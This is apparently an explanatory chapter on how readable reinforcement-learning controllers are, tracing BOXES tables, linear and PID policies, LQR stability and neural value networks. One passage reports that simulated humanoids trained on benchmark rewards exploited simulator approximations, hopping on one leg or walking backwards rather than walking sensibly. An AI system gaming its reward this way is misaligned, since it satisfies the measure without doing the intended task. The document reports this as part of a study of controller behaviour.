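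For a single decision, this table is about as interpretable as a controller can be. An operator finds the box, reads the switch and compares the two averages to see how close the decision was. This explanation is faithful because the table is the policy. The whole table is much harder to understand. It would fit on one page as a 15-by-15 grid of cells marked L or R, but most readers would struggle to describe the strategy behind it. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) reviews methods for learning readable control rules and leaves out reinforcement learning, neural and genetic methods because their output is often difficult to interpret.

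### A second element that predicts failure

BOXES learned nothing until the pole fell. In *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983) divided the learner into two parts. The first stored the policy as one adjustable weight per box. It added random noise to the current box's weight, then pushed right if the result was zero or more and left otherwise. The second part, the critic, learned to predict failure. This two-part learner was an early form of the actor-critic design.

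Barto, Sutton and Watkins, in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, later described the critic's task as estimating the value function of the current policy. In a slightly simplified form, when the system moves from s to s′ the critic calculates

error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and moves V(s) a small way in the direction of the error. The learner also uses the same number to judge the push. Take a reward of −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. If V(s) is −0.30 and the push leads to a box with a value of −0.60, the error is 0 − 0.54 + 0.30 = −0.24. The push becomes less likely from that box, although the pole is still standing. Boxes that the system left a few steps earlier share in the correction, by an amount that fades with time.

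The critic greatly improved performance. Rosen and colleagues ran the system with and without it ten times each, with 100 attempts per run and a limit of 500,000 steps per attempt. After 100 attempts, the policy element alone kept the pole up for an average of 1,578 steps, while the full system averaged 131,297. They then gave the policy element, instead of the critic, a reward for returning to a box already visited in the same attempt, because a system that keeps returning has avoided failing. With larger rewards for quicker returns, the average rose to about 400,000 steps.

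Colouring each box by the critic's value would show which combinations of angle and speed tend to end in a fall under the current policy. The policy and the critic can conflict, as they did in CoinRun, but with a lookup table an engineer could compare them box by box.

A learned table applies only to the machine that produced it. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto trained the 1983 learner, with 162 boxes, until it could balance the pole for 10,000 steps. When they then made the pole ten times heavier, performance dropped and the learner needed another 20 failures on average to recover, compared with 86 when it started from scratch with the heavy pole. They also made the pushes stronger in one direction than the other, roughly as if the track were tilted. A controller trained for one tilt did poorly on the opposite one, although after several rounds of retraining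 a single controller could handle both. The table's entries don't record the tilt or the weight of the pole, so a reader would have to find out separately which machine a table was for.

Selfridge and colleagues also added a penalty to the reward, one-tenth as large as the penalty for failure, whenever the pole was within one degree of vertical. The share of time the pole spent in that range fell from 22% to 8%. A larger penalty reduced it further but caused more failures, because the penalty for hitting the end of the track was then smaller by comparison. A designer could have predicted from the reward that failures would increase, but probably not how large the new penalty could be before this became a problem.

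### From many tables to eight lines

In *Controlling a Black-Box Simulation of a Spacecraft*, Sammut and Michie (1991) found that a BOXES controller usually becomes expert in only a small region of the state space, so a table learned in one successful run is less complete than it looks. The controller steers the cart and pole into states it has met often and keeps them there. If it starts in a different state, it may fail almost at once. A reader can't tell the well-tested switches from the guesses by looking at the switches alone, but the stored counts of pushes give some indication.

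Sammut and Michie therefore pooled the tables from many learning runs into one general strategy. They found that they could then simplify the boxes until readable rules emerged. The result had eight lines, two for each measurement. The controller goes through the measurements in the following order and acts on the first one that lies outside its thresholds:

| Order | Measurement | Below the lower threshold | Above the upper threshold |
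|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Angular velocity of the pole | Push left | Push right |
| 2 | Angle of the pole | Push left | Push right |
| 3 | Velocity of the cart | Push right | Push left |
| 4 | Position of the cart | Push right | Push left |

The controller responds to the pole first because a falling pole ends the attempt sooner than a drifting cart does.

Eight lines can replace a table of this kind because the order of the checks removes most of the detail. Suppose a table of 225 boxes has three intervals for each velocity and five each for the angle and the position, and only the middle interval of each counts as within the thresholds. The first two lines determine the action in the 150 boxes where the pole is rotating quickly. The two lines on angle cover 60 of the remaining 75, the lines on the cart's velocity cover 10 more, and those on its position cover another 4. In the one remaining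 box, nothing needs correcting.

The rule had the same logical structure as one that Makarovic had derived in 1987 from the equations of motion, the usual starting point of control theory. The learning program did not have those equations and learned only from how the system responded to its pushes. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the compressed rule describes how to balance a pole, rather than some accident of the training runs. The agreement covers only the order of the checks and the direction of the pushes, because Sammut and Michie printed the rule in a general form without numerical thresholds.

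### The same form of rule on a simulated satellite

A commercial client then asked Sammut and Michie to control the orientation of a satellite in a simulator. The client supplied the simulator only as compiled code, so they couldn't inspect its equations or parameters. The satellite started 10 degrees out on each of three axes (yaw, roll and pitch) and was turning at 0.025 degrees per second about each. The controller had to bring every angle within 3 degrees of zero and every rate of turn within 0.005 degrees per second, then keep them there with as little propellant as possible. The simulated atmosphere and the satellite's distribution of mass changed slowly during the run, and the controller was given no data on either.

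Sammut and Michie adapted the structure of the pole rule to the satellite by hand, without reinforcement learning. The rule checks a velocity, then the matching position, then moves on to the next dimension. They put pitch first, because it changed fastest when no thruster was firing, then roll and yaw. They set the thresholds slightly inside the client's target ranges, at 2 degrees and 0.002 degrees per second. This first version worked, but slowly, because it could fire only one thruster at a time.

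They next split the rule into three, one for each axis, so that all three thrusters could fire at once. This more than halved the time but still used a lot of propellant, since each thruster was either fully on or fully off. In the final version, they replaced each rule with a small table that also allowed half thrust, quarter thrust and no thrust. The table for yaw, which Sammut reprinted in 1996, was:

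| | Rate very negative | Rate negative | Rate OK | Rate positive | Rate very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw positive | ¼ | 0 | −¼ | −½ | −full |
| Yaw OK | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| Yaw negative | full | ½ | ¼ | 0 | −¼ |

In the top left cell, the satellite points too far in the positive direction but is already swinging back fast, so a quarter thrust slows it down. The table for roll was the same. The table for pitch used somewhat more thrust when the angle needed correcting but the rate was acceptable, because the satellite turned out to have more inertia about that axis.

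| Version | Time to bring under control | Propellant used |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, one thruster at a time, full thrust | 8,700 s | 11.2 units |
| Three rules, thrusters independent, full thrust | 4,090 s | 7.68 units |
| Three tables with graded thrust | 5,290 s | 1.66 units |

The final version took 29% longer than the second but used 78% less propellant. The client said this version did slightly better than the client's own controller, which engineers had designed by conventional methods with full knowledge of the equations. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the client disclosed nothing else and the runs all began from the same starting state. Sammut and Michie called for more experiments to find out how general and robust the form of the rule was.

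The experiment shows more about how people can use a readable policy. The cart's table of left and right switches would have been useless on a spacecraft, but people could carry over the eight-line rule because they understood why it worked. They could also see what was wrong with it. Sammut and Michie admit that the analogy with the pole led them to assume, falsely, that the controller must check the measurements in strict sequence. They dropped the assumption after one trial, and the whole series of experiments took less than two days. But people had to adapt the rule themselves. In a 2025 test aboard an orbiting satellite, by contrast, reinforcement learning did produce the controller.

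### How tables grow

If engineers divide each of d measurements into n intervals, the lookup table has n^d boxes. The figures below use ten intervals per measurement. The third column assumes the learner makes 50 decisions a second and enters a new box each time, and the last column assumes a person reads one entry per second without stopping.

| Measurements | Boxes | Time to visit each box once | Time to read the table |
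|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 6 years | 317 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 63 billion years | 3 trillion years |

Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. He developed dynamic programming, a family of methods for calculating the best policy from a complete model of the system. Learning needs far more than one visit per box, so the third column is very optimistic. Ordinary equipment also runs into the problem. Barto cites an estimate that four lifts serving ten floors have more than 10²² states, even when the continuous measurements are roughly rounded.

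Even with only three intervals per measurement, 20 measurements give about 3.5 billion boxes, and such coarse boxes group together states that may need different actions. Choosing the thresholds also puts human knowledge into the table. According to Sammut, this was easy for the satellite because its designers had already specified which ranges were optimal, acceptable and unacceptable. That is why the boxes have names an operator would recognize.

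A better solution is to divide the problem among several tables. The satellite's three tables have 15 cells each, for a total of 45, while a single table covering all six measurements at the same resolution would have 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375. The division worked even though the axes affect one another, because each table corrects the disturbances that the other thrusters cause. Engineers can also use a table for a smaller task. *Application of the BOXES methodology to continuous systems* (1993) used BOXES to adjust two of the three terms of a standard industrial controller instead of replacing it.

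In many large problems, most of the boxes stand for states that almost never occur. A learner can ignore these states, which Barto considers a major reason why reinforcement learning can cope with problems too large for exhaustive calculation. Ignoring them is less useful to a safety assessor, because accidents tend to happen in rare states.

Barto also recalls that in 1967 Popplestone proposed interpolating between stored entries so that a program could respond to new cases. Function approximation now does this, but it removes the property that made tables easy to inspect, which is that correcting one entry changes only one decision. Changing one parameter of a network may alter the controller's behaviour in states that nobody has looked at.

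## Linear controllers: policies that can be read as equations

The simplest formula that can replace a table is a weighted sum of the measurements, like the four-weight rule for the cart and pole. Changing one weight alters the action in nearly every state, but a reader can calculate the exact change. Control engineers derived controllers of this form from equations long before reinforcement learning could produce them, and their theory can be used to check a learned controller.

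### Reinforcement learning as optimal control

Bellman's dynamic programming rests on one observation: whatever the first action is, the rest of the plan should be the best one from the state it leads to. Control engineers usually minimize a cost instead of maximizing a reward, which only changes the sign. If x is the state and u the action, and nothing is random, the observation becomes the Bellman equation:

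V(x) = the lowest value, over all u, of [ cost(x, u) + γV(next state) ]

Dynamic programming solves this equation with a model that predicts the next state. Q-learning moves its estimates towards a solution of the same equation, using observed next states instead of a model.

Sutton, Barto and Williams explained this connection to control engineers at a 1991 conference, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. They distinguished tracking problems, where the controller follows a known reference such as a set temperature, from optimal control problems, where the designers state only an overall objective. For example, nobody can write down in advance how each limb of a walking robot should move, but designers can specify that it should go forward without falling over or damaging itself. When engineers have no accurate model of the system, an indirect method estimates one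 from data and calculates the controller from it, while a direct method adjusts the controller without a model. Q-learning is a direct method for optimal control.

A direct method such as Q-learning needs far less computation at each step than an indirect method, although Sutton and colleagues conceded that this matters little for linear tracking problems, where the calculation is easy anyway. However, Q-learning makes the controller harder to understand because it does not produce an estimated model that an engineer can compare with the physics, whereas an indirect method does.

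### Why the best policy is linear

The linear quadratic regulator is the standard problem in which the best controller is a weighted sum. Its task is to bring the state to zero and keep it there. With one measurement and one action, it assumes:

next x = ax + bu

cost = ex² + fu²

Here a, b, e and f are constants, and e and f are positive. Few machines follow such an equation exactly, but many follow it approximately near their normal operating point, as a pole does when it is close to vertical.

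The form of the solution follows from working backwards. If no steps remain, the remaining cost is zero, which is 0 × x². Now suppose that the lowest cost with some number of steps remaining is px². With one more step to go, taking action u costs in total:

Q(x, u) = ex² + fu² + γp(ax + bu)²

Multiplying out the bracket and collecting terms gives:

Q(x, u) = H₁₁x² + 2H₁₂xu + H₂₂u²

where H₁₁ = e + γpa², H₁₂ = γpab and H₂₂ = f + γpb². For a fixed x, this is an upward-opening parabola in u, and its lowest point is at:

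u = −(H₁₂ / H₂₂) x

The best action is therefore a constant times the state. Substituting this action into Q leaves only multiples of x², so the value function is still quadratic, with a new p. Under standard conditions, p converges to a fixed number as the steps repeat, and so does the constant in the policy. The same argument works with many measurements, except that the H values become blocks of a matrix and the policy becomes −H₂₂⁻¹H₂₁x.

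Bradtke's *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Linear Quadratic Regulation* uses this structure to learn a controller without knowing a or b. The method starts with any controller that keeps the system stable and adds random noise to its actions for exploration. It estimates H from the observed states, actions and costs, uses the matrix to compute a better policy, and repeats. This procedure provably converges to the best policy for a large class of linear systems. The proof requires the Q-function to be quadratic, as it is here.

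Bradtke tested the method on a simulated flexible beam, supported at both ends and pushed at a single point. The beam has 20 state variables and one action, so H has 21 × 22 / 2 = 231 distinct entries. The learner spent 500 time steps on each policy. After eight rounds, or 4,000 steps, the policy was so close to optimal that rounding errors limited further improvement. The finished policy has 20 weights, far fewer than the number of entries a table over 20 variables would need.

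### A second solution that makes the system unstable

Bradtke's method evaluates one policy at a time. Watkins's original rule instead tries to learn the Q-function of the best policy directly, and Bradtke showed with a very small example how this can fail. Let all four constants be 1 and γ be 0.9. Then p stops changing when 0.9p² − 0.8p − 1 = 0, which has two roots.

| | Correct solution | False solution |
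|---|---|---|
| H₁₁ and H₂₂ | 2.4296 | 0.3704 |
| H₁₂ | 1.4296 | −0.6296 |
| Action | −0.588x | +1.70x |
| Next state | 0.412x | 2.70x |
| State after three steps, starting at 1 | 0.07 | 19.7 |
| Predicted total cost, starting at 1 | 1.59 | −0.70 |

Both matrices satisfy the learning rule's equation. In Bradtke's experiments, the rule converged to either matrix if its initial estimates were close enough to that matrix.

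A reader who knows that the next state is x + u can see the fault, because an action of +1.70x pushes the state further from zero. Knowing the policy alone would not be enough, because if the actuator worked in reverse, so that the next state was x − u, the same policy would turn x into −0.70x and be stable. A reader who doesn't know the system equation can still find a clue in the matrix, which predicts a negative total cost although no single step can cost less than zero.

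The problem gets worse with more state variables. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) proves that for a linear system with n state variables, under common conditions, the Bellman equation has at least (2n)!/(n!)² solutions, only one of which gives a stable system. This minimum is two for Bradtke's example, 70 for four variables and about 138 billion for twenty. The paper also describes a neural network trained to solve the equation for a two-variable system. The network's average squared error fell below 0.0001, but the resulting policy drove the state away from the target, so an engineer could not have detected the failure from the training error.

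They built the network so that its output is always zero at the target and positive everywhere else, which rules out solutions like Bradtke's second one. On a simulated cart and pole and a simulated drone, training this network consistently produced a stable solution, while an ordinary network reached an equally small error with an unstable one. The design suits tasks that end at rest in one state, but not walking, where the desired motion is a repeating cycle.

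### When a value function proves stability

The redesigned network works because it makes the value function a Lyapunov function. Under the standard definition, given in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025), a Lyapunov function assigns every state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step than before it. The energy of a ball rolling to rest in a bowl behaves similarly. Finding such a function proves that the state will approach the target, so engineers don't have to trace individual paths.

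Without discounting, the value function of the best policy usually qualifies. The cost from the present state is the cost of this step plus the cost from the next state, so:

V(next state) = V(x) − cost

V therefore falls at every step that costs anything. With discounting, the relation becomes:

V(next state) = [ V(x) − cost ] / γ

Dividing by γ makes the result larger, so V now falls only if the cost of the present step exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). Bradtke's correct solution meets this condition, since that cost is about 1.35x² and the threshold is about 0.16x².

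Another example from Long and colleagues can fail the test. The next state is 2x + u, so the state doubles if the controller does nothing, and the cost is again x² + u². The optimal policy is stable only if γ is greater than 1/3. With γ = 0.2, the formulas above give an action of −0.62x and a next state of 1.38x. This policy minimizes the discounted cost, but the state grows without limit, because the cost at each step counts only a fifth as much as the cost at the step before.

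Engineers rarely choose a discount factor as low as 0.2, but a milder version of the problem occurs at ordinary values. *Data-driven optimal control via linear programming* (2023) shows that the discounted cost of a linear policy stays finite as long as the state grows by a factor of less than 1/√γ per step. For γ = 0.9 this limit is 1.054, so the state could grow by 5% at every step and its value would still be finite. An accurate value function is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the policy is stable.

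The test can also fail for a stable controller. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-variable example in which the best controller is unstable for discount factors γ between 0.02 and 0.12 and stable for all others. But its value function V is a Lyapunov function only when γ is 0.97 or higher. At γ = 0.95, the state always returns to the target even though V rises on some steps.

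Engineers can check whether a linear system is stable without the Lyapunov function V. They combine the policy with the system equation and calculate the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which show how much disturbances grow or shrink at each step. The system is stable if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size. This calculation requires a model of the system, which direct methods do not estimate. No equivalent calculation covers every state of a nonlinear system, so Long and colleagues train neural networks to provide Lyapunov functions for such systems.

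### Linear policies on simulated robots

By 2017, researchers had largely moved to neural networks for difficult control tasks. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) asked whether the networks were necessary in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. They trained linear policies on six simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that had become the field's standard test: a swimmer, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. Each policy computed motor commands as weighted sums of joint positions, joint speeds and similar measurements. On the swimmer, the linear policy scored almost three times as high as a published neural network. On the other five bodies, the linear policies reached between 86% and nearly 100% of the network's score.

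A year later, *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) simplified the training as well. The method runs the robot twice, once with a small random change added to all the weights and once with the same change subtracted. It then shifts the weights towards whichever version earned more reward, in proportion to the difference. It needs no neural network or value function, so the policy is the only thing to interpret. On the humanoid, it found linear policies with average rewards above 11,500, the highest reported at the time.

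These scores are less impressive than they look. The humanoid's reward included 5 points for every step without a fall, so standing still for a full run of 1,000 steps earned almost 5,000. Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear humanoid scored 6,440, although they checked by eye that their policies could do the tasks. When Mania and colleagues repeated their training with 100 different random seeds, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% on the walker. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concluded that the tasks seemed to be more about exploiting the simulator's approximations than learning sensible ways to walk.

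The policies were also fragile. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the walker moved well if it started upright and close to its usual stride, but a small push made it fall and it couldn't get up. This was at least partly due to the narrow training. When they started some runs with the robot lying on the ground, a linear policy learned to stand up and move forward, though its gait was less efficient than a neural network's. The best policy in that test was a weighted sum of 500 fixed, randomly chosen sine functions of the measurements. Its output is still linear in its weights, but a person can no longer tell what each weight means.

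Later results were mixed. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020), linear policies learned to copy demonstrations on several of the same tasks but were not competitive on the ant and the humanoid. Research on walking robots mostly kept using networks. *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024), for example, used a network with three layers of 512 units for a simulated four-legged robot. Controllers are also now expected to do far more than the 2018 tasks required. The humanoid controller in *Learning Reusable Hybrid Motion Priors for Humanoid Locomotion from Motion Imitation* (2026) switches between standing, walking and running on command. In simulation it recovered from about 98% of sudden shoves that changed its speed by 3 to 5 metres per second, and it also ran on a physical robot without further training. The 2017–18 experiments show that networks were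 unnecessary for the benchmarks of the time, but they don't show that linear policies are enough for walking.

### How readable a large matrix is

The hopper has 11 measurements and 3 motors, so its linear policy has 33 weights. The ant's policy has 888 weights, and the humanoid's, with 376 measurements and 17 motors, has 6,392. All three policies have the same mathematical form, but only the hopper's fits comfortably on a page.

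Some of the advantages remain however large the controller is. The command to a motor is the sum of one term per measurement, so an engineer can sort the terms and see exactly which ones produced a particular command. This breakdown is the calculation the policy performs, whereas a similar breakdown for a neural network is usually an approximation.

The weights themselves are harder to interpret. Many of the humanoid's measurements rise and fall together, so the effects of two large weights of opposite sign may nearly cancel, and neither weight means much alone. Mania and colleagues could also train the humanoid only after subtracting each measurement's average and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated during training. A weight of 2 on a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.1 is therefore a weight of 20 per unit of the original measurement. Readers who compare the stored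 weights without converting them will misjudge which measurements matter. If a measurement hardly varied during training, the method sets its influence to zero, so the policy will ignore it even if it starts to vary in use.

The larger difficulty is that a linear policy doesn't make the robot's motion linear. Bradtke's action of +1.70x was informative only alongside the equation x + u. A humanoid's feet strike and leave the ground, so no single matrix describes the effect of its motor commands. An engineer can't tell from the 6,392 weights whether the robot walks forward or hops on one leg, and has to run the simulator to find out, just as with a neural network.

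### PID control with learned gains

Most industrial feedback loops already use a linear controller with only three weights. A proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller starts from the error e, which is the target minus the measurement, and calculates:

u = K_p e + K_i I + K_d D

A PID controller's output is a weighted sum of the current error (P), the error accumulated over time (I) and the error's current rate of change (D). In a heating system, P responds to a room that is too cold now, I responds to one that has stayed slightly too cold for an hour, and D reduces the heating when the room is warming quickly. The three weights are called gains. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) notes that the gains specify the controller completely and that a technician can directly observe how they affect its response.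 It lists the opacity of learned controllers as a persistent limitation.

Choosing the gains can take trial and error. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe technicians raising a gain until the system oscillates and then cutting it by about half. Reinforcement learning can be used to choose the gains instead, without changing the controller's form. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), many approaches in process plants augment the PID controller instead of replacing it. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) tuned PID gains with a simple random search similar to the one used for the simulated robots.

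Keeping the simple form may sacrifice little performance. In *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026) point out that a PID controller is exactly a small recurrent network (one with memory) whose three trainable weights correspond to the gains. They then added a larger network to it and tested the combination on three families of simulated plants. Starting from a heavily tuned PID controller, the combination lowered the long-run cost by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9%. Starting from generic gains, it missed the 5% improvement target in every family and did worse than the tuned PID controller in two of them. The tuned controller was a demanding baseline, because the search for its gains used at least 650 times the budget of one training run.

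The controller's readability depends on how often the learner changes the gains. In *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020), the policy is a PID controller whose gains are the learned weights. A deep network evaluates the controller's actions during training, but the gains change only between runs, so an operator can read the current controller as a short equation. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) lets the learner set one parameter at each step of a chemical plant's operating recipe, within a range that experts have certified.

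Garcés, Rojas and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, go much further and let a neural network adjust all three gains at every time step:

new gain = old gain + the network's adjustment, kept between fixed limits

The network receives the measurement, the target, the error, the previous command, the current gains and the time elapsed in the training run. The tests used a simple simulated plant with noisy, delayed and sometimes missing measurements, and included attacks that falsified or froze the sensor signal. The controller tracked its target accurately, although it reacted sharply around the attacks.

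At any one moment, this controller is as readable as an ordinary PID controller. If the error is 2, the accumulated error 5 and the rate of change −1, and the gains are 3, 0.4 and 0.5, the command is 6 + 2 − 0.5 = 7.5, which an operator can check by hand. One step later the gains may be 3.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and the equation doesn't show why they changed. The reason lies in the network, which can be very large compared with the number of gains it adjusts. In *Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning via Physics-Constrained Meta-Learning* (2025), a network with 23 inputs and two layers of 256 units, or about 72,000 parameters, adjusts only two gains. The elapsed time that Garcés and colleagues supply is a further concern, because time elapsed in a training run has no equivalent in a plant that runs continuously.

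A controller whose gains change can be unsafe even if each set of gains is safe on its own. Suppose a system has two measurements and a network switches between two settings. At each step, the first setting replaces measurement 1 with twice measurement 2 and sets measurement 2 to zero. The second does the same with the measurements swapped. Either setting alone brings both measurements to zero within two steps. But if the measurements start at 0 and 1 and the network alternates between the settings, beginning with the first, the nonzero measurement doubles at every step. Garcés and colleagues intend the limits on the gains to keep the system safe, but they leave a proof of stability to future work.

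The limits are still useful to an operator, who can calculate the largest and smallest command the controller could give for any error without knowing anything about the network. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a different safeguard, which returns the system to fixed baseline gains if performance drops too far during a run.

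## What changes when the policy and value function become neural networks

In a linear controller, a measurement has the same influence on the output in every state. In a neural network, that influence can change with the state, because the measurements pass through layers of units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and then apply a fixed nonlinear function. Networks let reinforcement learning handle problems that no table or weighted sum could represent, but they lack most of what made the earlier controllers readable.

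### From pole balancing to pixels

Anderson's 1987 pole balancer had one network for the policy and another for the value function, with 35 weights each. When Anderson left out the hidden layer, the layer of units between the inputs and the output, the system averaged about 16 steps per attempt, hardly better than random pushes. A weighted sum is enough for the policy but not for the value function. The pole is likely to fall when its angle and angular velocity are both large in the same direction, whether left or right, and a weighted sum that is low at one of these extremes is high at the other. The hidden units let the network give both extremes a low value. The 1983 learner had done this with a table whose thresholds people had to choose.

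Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992, used a neural network to estimate the chance of winning from a position, and chose the move that led to the position with the highest estimate. It learned by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, so a table of values would have had no useful entry for most positions in a new game. The network could estimate their values from what it had learned about similar positions.

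In the early 2000s, Andrew Ng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to fly an unmanned helicopter. They fitted a model of its motion to recordings of a human pilot's flights, trained a controller in the resulting simulator and then used it to fly the real helicopter. Position, orientation and their rates of change make 12 measurements, so a table that divided each into ten intervals would need a trillion entries. The hovering controller was instead a small formula with some nonlinear terms. Engineers had chosen which measurements fed which control, so its structure still reflected the physics.

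In 2013, researchers at DeepMind presented the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score, and a longer article followed in *Nature* in 2015. The network received images of 84 × 84 grey pixels, and engineers no longer had to decide which measurements to extract from them. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a table covering every possible image would need more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ entries. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, deep Q-learning still relies on the Bellman equation but replaces the exact table with a network.

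### How many numbers define a network

Suppose a Q-network for the cart and pole has four inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output for each push. Every unit has one weight per input plus a constant, so the count is:

- first layer: 4 × 256 + 256 = 1,280
- second layer: 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792
- outputs: 256 × 2 + 2 = 514

| Controller | Numbers that define it |
|---|---|
| Linear rule for the cart and pole | 4 |
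| Anderson's policy network | 35 |
| BOXES table | 225 |
| Network with two layers of 256 units | 67,586 |
| A later version of DQN, for one Atari game | about 1.7 million |

Many control networks are smaller. *Boundary Control of a Modified Timoshenko-Ehrenfest Beam via Reduced-Order Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network with two layers of 64 units to control a flexible beam by acting on one end. A network of that size for the simulated hopper would have 5,123 parameters, compared with 33 for the linear policy.

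For problems with many measurements, however, a network is far more compact than a table. With 20 measurements, the network with 256 units per layer has about 72,000 parameters, while a table with ten intervals per measurement has 10²⁰ boxes. Size is only part of the problem, because an operator can use a table of 67,586 boxes by finding the right one, whereas a single output of the network may depend on nearly all its parameters. Working out one push by hand would take about 67,000 multiplications, or almost 19 hours at one per second.

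If the action is a motor command that can take any value, finding the action with the highest Q-value requires a search. Most methods avoid the search by training a second network to supply the action, but then the reader has to understand that network too. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) instead builds the Q-function around learned control points that make its maximum easy to find, so the controller needs no separate policy network.

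### Why a single weight has no meaning of its own

In a linear policy, a weight of 2 on the pole's angle means that one more degree adds 2 to the sum. Now suppose that a hidden unit computes

h = the larger of 0 and (2 × angle + angular velocity − 3)

and adds 0.5h to the score for pushing right. If an engineer multiplies all three numbers inside the bracket by ten and changes 0.5 to 0.05, the controller behaves exactly as before. The weight on the angle is now 20 instead of 2, but the angle matters no more than it did. The engineer can also swap any two units in a layer, together with their connections, without changing any output. Neither the size of a weight nor its position in the network says much on its own.

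The effect of a weight also depends on the state. When the bracket is negative, the unit outputs 0, and a small change in the angle does not change that output. In a network with a second hidden layer, the unit's output feeds into up to 256 more units, whose responses also depend on the state.

A hidden unit can have a recognizable pattern of activity and still have little effect on the network's output. Anderson plotted the output of one unit in the policy network and found that it responded clearly to the pole's motion, but by the end of training the unit had no significant effect on the pushes. Anderson suggested that it may have helped early on, until the direct connections from the inputs began to do the same job.

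If a camera replaces the four sensors, the individual inputs also no longer correspond to named physical quantities. A given pixel may show the pole at one moment and the wall behind it at the next. The pole's angle depends on many pixels together, and its angular velocity can be found only by comparing successive images. The network has to compute both internally, and no label identifies the units that represent them. To find out how the controller would respond if the pole leaned one more degree, an engineer has to produce a realistic new image.

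### The accuracy of value networks

The individual weights of a value network have no labels, but its output is meant to estimate expected future reward. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested how accurate that estimate is. On simulated robots, they examined PPO and TRPO, two popular actor-critic methods that try to limit how much each update changes the policy. The policy and value networks each had two layers of 64 units.

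On data held out from training, the value network predicted its training target well. That target is partly built from the network's own earlier estimates. Compared with the returns the robot actually obtained, the network's estimates were off by about 50%. Some of that gap may be chance, because returns vary even from the same state. But on the training data the estimates were close to the actual returns too, so much of the problem was a failure to generalize.

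Ilyas and colleagues also checked the gradient, the direction in which the method changes the policy's parameters to increase reward. Standard implementations estimate it from about 2,000 steps of experience. The researchers compared these estimates with a "true" gradient averaged over ten million steps. On the humanoid, the two directions were very different, and their agreement worsened as training progressed. The agreement was sometimes zero or negative, although the robot kept improving.

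A better value function, fitted to five million steps, made the gradient estimates much steadier than the ordinary value network did. Yet robots trained without a value network earned almost ten times less reward than those trained with the ordinary one. A value network can evidently be good enough for training but too inaccurate to show to an operator.

Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, argue that the value network often gets too few updates to keep up with the policy. In chaotic motion, a small change in the policy can sharply alter the returns. When they increased only the number of value updates, the most basic policy-gradient method matched or beat PPO on the standard simulated robots.

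The value network learns from states the current policy visits, but the next policy may visit others. In *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*, Sandhu and Parr (2026) keep the policy under evaluation fixed while a second policy collects data in states the next version is likely to visit. They update the first policy only when the value estimates settle. The method matched or exceeded existing ones on games and simulated control, but its guarantee assumes a limit on value errors that deep networks do not ensure.

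A value network's estimates can correlate closely with measured returns and still often fail to identify the best action. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained a controller for the ventilation of a simulated four-zone building. To check its Q-network, they applied each candidate action for five minutes, let the trained controller run the building for the rest of the day and recorded the return. Across 470 candidates, the Q-network's estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with these returns, but it picked the best action in only 7 of 30 states. Choosing at random from the roughly 16 candidates per state would have picked the best action in about two.

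These results are compatible because most of the variation in returns is between states, not between actions in the same state. Suppose the true returns of two actions are −100.0 and −100.2 on a hot afternoon, and −20.0 and −20.2 on a mild morning. A network that is wrong by 0.3 can track the difference between the two states almost perfectly and still rank the actions in the wrong order. An operator needs that ranking to understand why the controller opened one damper instead of another. The controller still used 4.5% less electricity than a standard rule-based one and complied better with the temperature and carbon dioxide limits.

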